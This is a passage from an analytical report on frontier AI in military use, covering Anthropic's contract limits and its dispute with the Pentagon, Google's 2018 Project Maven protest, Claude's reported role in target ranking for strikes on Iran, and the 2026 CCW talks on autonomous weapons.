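The charge of being anti-democratic is harder to dismiss. Amodei, unlike Trump, was not elected, so it is reasonable to ask why his company should decide what the army may do. Much of the answer is in the court record, which shows that Anthropic refused to allow some uses of its own models but did not try to stop the Pentagon from using others, and offered to help it switch. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

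The comparison with a shop works less well when there is only one shop. Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on classified networks and said that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, so for a while its limits probably restricted what the military could do with frontier models on classified data. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI's agreement greatly weakened this objection by giving the Pentagon another supplier.

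A commenter on the effective altruism forum feared for the movement's standing with Trump and his supporters. The concern was realistic, since Hegseth had attacked effective altruism by name. But silence may not have helped, because Hegseth had blamed the movement for Anthropic's refusal regardless of what its members said.

### What did Anthropic's limits leave out?

Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. If a later Claude model passed reliability tests, Anthropic could agree to supply it for such weapons without contradicting anything it said in February.

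Anthropic gave up its contract to keep two limits. Its surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it is not clear that either limit would have protected the foreign trade unionists in Stephen Fowler's 2024 example.

Neither limit covered decision support, such as software that ranks buildings for an officer to approve. In April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic was therefore refusing a future use while it supplied models for the planning that disarmament groups already objected to. The refusal still mattered, because limits are easier to set before a customer depends on the uses they forbid.

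### What were the safety groups defending?

If Hegseth had ended the contract amicably in February and bought from OpenAI, people who mainly wanted a limit on weapons should have objected almost as strongly, because the military would have ended up with the same uses of AI. People who cared about the rule of law would have had little to complain about, since the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic's supporters would have regretted the lost business and perhaps blamed OpenAI.

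Most of Anthropic's support in court was about the rule of law. The former judges, civil liberties groups and trade associations had no common view on military AI, and Anthropic's central claims concerned retaliation, fair procedure and the limits of Hegseth's powers. The Future of Life Institute defended a limit on weapons most clearly, because it asked for a prohibition that would also bind Anthropic.

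The reaction of individual safety writers is harder to classify, because for them defending Anthropic's right to refuse was largely the same as defending AI safety. Alexander and Wiblin both focused on the government's treatment of Anthropic, which suggests that they cared more about the punishment than about the contract. But they had good reason to think that the punishment threatened safety work. If the government can ruin a company for keeping a safeguard, other companies have less reason to adopt any, including safeguards against the catastrophes these writers fear most.

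That overlap makes it hard to test whether loyalty to Anthropic also played a part. The best evidence would be how the same people treated xAI and Google, which the January memorandum also covered. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, these companies had accepted without objecting what Anthropic refused, and anyone whose main worry was autonomous weapons had at least as much reason to protest against them.

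## Did protest or engagement change what companies and governments did?

Neither the critics nor the supporters of defence contracts have stopped the American military from using frontier AI to help choose targets. Worker protest did make Google leave a Pentagon project in 2018. Anthropic kept two limits in its contracts until the Pentagon banned the company. The campaign for a treaty has persuaded most governments but has not yet produced a law. How much credit each strategy deserves depends on what would probably have happened without it.

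### Project Maven in 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project used image recognition to pick out objects such as vehicles and buildings. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its employees found out from press reports in March 2018.

The next month, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. The employees were therefore objecting to a decision support system, a kind of use that Anthropic's two limits did not cover in 2026.

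Stop Killer Robots supported the protest but did not start it. Its member the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published an open letter in May backing the employees. Lucy Suchman co-wrote the letter, and more than 1,000 academics signed it. The petition and the resignations probably mattered more to Google, which needed the people who were threatening to leave.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Google published its AI principles six days later. The principles still allowed some military work, so the employees got only part of the policy they had asked for.

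Without the protest, Google would almost certainly have stayed in Project Maven. Managers expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails that reporters obtained. Google's AI principles also seem to have influenced a later decision. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have withdrawn because it expected to lose. In December 2022 it accepted a share of the replacement contract.

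The protest changed the Pentagon's plans much less, because Palantir took on much of the work that became the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon may have lost some time and skilled engineers, but nobody has shown how much.

### Protest since February 2025

Google's employees had less success when the company dropped its weapons pledge. Parul Koul, a software engineer who led the union at Google's parent company, complained that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public, according to Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025). She said employees had long felt that Google should stay out of "the business of war", the phrase from the 2018 letter. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, thought the company would probably now deploy technology that can kill people. Google did not restore the pledge,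 and five months later it accepted its Pentagon agreement.

Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in 2026 some employees at Google and OpenAI supported their competitor Anthropic in court, and that the executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest days after OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon. Neither company is known to have given up a defence contract as a result. The searches for this comparison did not cover staff letters from 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether as many people signed them as in 2018.

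The Google employees who protested in 2018 had some advantages that later protesters lacked. They were opposing one small contract with an end date, whereas when Google deleted a paragraph in February 2025, there was no new project to cancel. Google could also leave Maven in 2018 without being punished, but by March 2026 every supplier had seen the government punish Anthropic.

The Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, and xAI was supplying Grok. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". Employees at one company can therefore achieve little unless employees at its competitors refuse too, so the support for Anthropic from Google and OpenAI staff matters more than its results so far suggest.

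### Claude inside Maven

Hours after President Trump banned Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, the United States began bombing Iran. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to press reports, the military planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, which included Claude. Most of the details come from unnamed Washington Post sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays them and gives the number of sources for each.

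| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Maven helped commanders identify and rank targets in real time | Three unnamed people |
| Before the attack, Maven with Claude produced hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates and a ranking | Two unnamed people |
| Much of the military uses the combination every day | Two unnamed people |
| Preparation that took weeks now happens almost in real time | One unnamed person |
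| The government would use its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to cut off access | One unnamed person |

The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post's questions, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal had separately reported that Claude was used in Iran, so that basic claim is fairly solid. It is less clear what Claude itself did, because the reports mostly describe the whole system. Turning an officer's question into a database search would be a very different role from ranking the targets.

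Besides finding targets, the system may also have recommended weapons for each strike and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds, according to a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. An officer who gets the target, the weapon and the legal argument from the same system has little independent information on which to base an objection. David Leslie, who studies technology ethics at Queen Mary University of London, called the danger "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking.

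On the first day of the bombing, a missile hit a school in southern Iran. State media said it killed 165 people, many of them children, but The Decoder noted that nobody had independently verified the figure. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. In June, Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

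### What did engagement secure?

Amodei's answer is the best evidence of how well Anthropic could verify whether its limits were followed. Even after a strike that drew worldwide attention, he could not say whether the company's model had been involved. Only the government and perhaps Palantir could check, and both had reasons not to disclose the answer.

The reported use in Iran would also have complied with Anthropic's limits if officers approved the strikes, because the targets were foreign and a person would formally have made each decision. The limits lasted until the Pentagon banned the company, and no breach is publicly known.

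OpenAI tried a different kind of limit, on where its models could run. Its national security chief wrote that they would run only in the cloud and not at "the edge", meaning on the drone or other equipment in the field. She argued that an autonomous weapon needs its model on board, so nobody could build OpenAI's models directly into one. The argument has some force, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot get answers from a distant server. Checking where a model runs is also easier than checking what a customer asks it.

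The cloud rule keeps the model out of the weapon, but a model in the cloud could still choose a target and send it to a drone that steers itself. The rule would also have allowed the work that Claude reportedly did in Iran, since Claude reached Palantir's platform through Amazon's cloud.

Supporters of engagement had hoped that working with the government would make it more careful about AI, a benefit that could outweigh weak contract limits. So far, the Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction. Hiebert reports that in his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI and planned to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. No contract term requiring outside testing or accident reports has become public.

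If Anthropic had stayed out, the Pentagon would probably have put another company's model into Maven some months later, as Microsoft's arrangement with Palantir suggests. It is much harder to know whether the two limits prevented anything, because that depends on what officials wanted to do with Claude but decided not to try. Anthropic's engagement had one unplanned benefit, which was that its lawsuit made the terms public.

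### How consensus works in the CCW

A supplier can rewrite its own rules, and a defence secretary can negotiate their removal, but neither could do this to a treaty. The campaigners' main forum is the CCW, a 1980 convention with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so supporters of a proposal have to weaken it until the most reluctant government accepts it. The member states last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers.

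In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, reports that 42 states supported negotiating on the basis of this draft in September 2025 and more than 70 did a year later (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

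The draft became weaker as its support grew. At the experts' last session in September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing it. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that they removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That provision was probably the most relevant to frontier AI companies, because it would have required somebody to examine the target lists that systems like Maven produce.

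### The Seventh Review Conference

The members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, 50 states led by Ireland had proposed a similar timetable, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

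The United States preferred to let each country control its own weapons under existing law. Russia objected to any negotiations. It blocked the agenda on the Monday, which led the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Much of the bargaining moved to private talks.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Thursday evening the main phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected all those words. By half past three, "elaborate"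 had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Any member can then block that too.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. But according to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had deliberately stalled, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans had also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, however. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

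Russia's resistance may also have spared other governments from having to refuse. According to the same account, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. However, Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the 50 states that had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. Both outlets were relaying the Guardian's reporting, so one may have misread it, or the two governments may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result.

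### What did the campaigners do next?

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She pointed out that armies were already using AI "in the targeting cycle", so the coalition now draws on its wider mandate when it argues for a treaty, though the treaty may not cover such systems. The coalition also complained that states had shut civil society out of many discussions.

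The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It urged governments to act on an October vote in which 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had supported negotiations. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

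In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark blamed the consensus rule and asked states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as an alternative before the conference began. Decisions there need a majority, so Russia could not block negotiations on its own.

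The two organisations have worked together since at least 2017, when the coalition hosted the Geneva launch of *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the institute and Stuart Russell in which tiny drones hunt and kill people. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. The institute does not name Stop Killer Robots among the sponsors, but both groups wanted the same result in Geneva.

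### Would a treaty have changed the contracts?

When the CCW failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, governments that wanted bans negotiated separate treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the Pentagon, but it could still affect suppliers, because allied governments might refuse to buy the weapons and investors might avoid the companies that make them.

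The great powers have not accepted voluntary agreements more readily than binding ones. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Hiebert writes that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain, signed the follow-up, and that the United States and China did not. The follow-up was not legally binding, so fear of legal obligation probably does not explain the American refusal.

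The campaign seems to have changed what governments said they wanted. Without it, diplomats would probably still have discussed autonomous weapons, because armies were developing them and wars such as the one in Ukraine made the weapons hard to ignore, but 163 states would have been much less likely to vote for negotiations. No frontier AI company is known to have changed a policy or turned down a contract because of the diplomatic talks.

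### Could Congress write the limits into law?

An American law would bind the Pentagon without Russia's consent. We did not search for bills introduced since the dispute with Anthropic, so we do not know whether anyone in Congress has proposed the company's two limits. Two earlier bills show what such a law might look like.

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A similar spending ban could cover conventional weapons, although Congress would have to define human control more precisely than the Pentagon's directive does.

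The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill addressed a concern similar to Anthropic's about surveillance. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data, such as location records, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain.

To become law, a bill adopting Anthropic's limits would need either the signature of the president, who banned the company for keeping those limits, or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.
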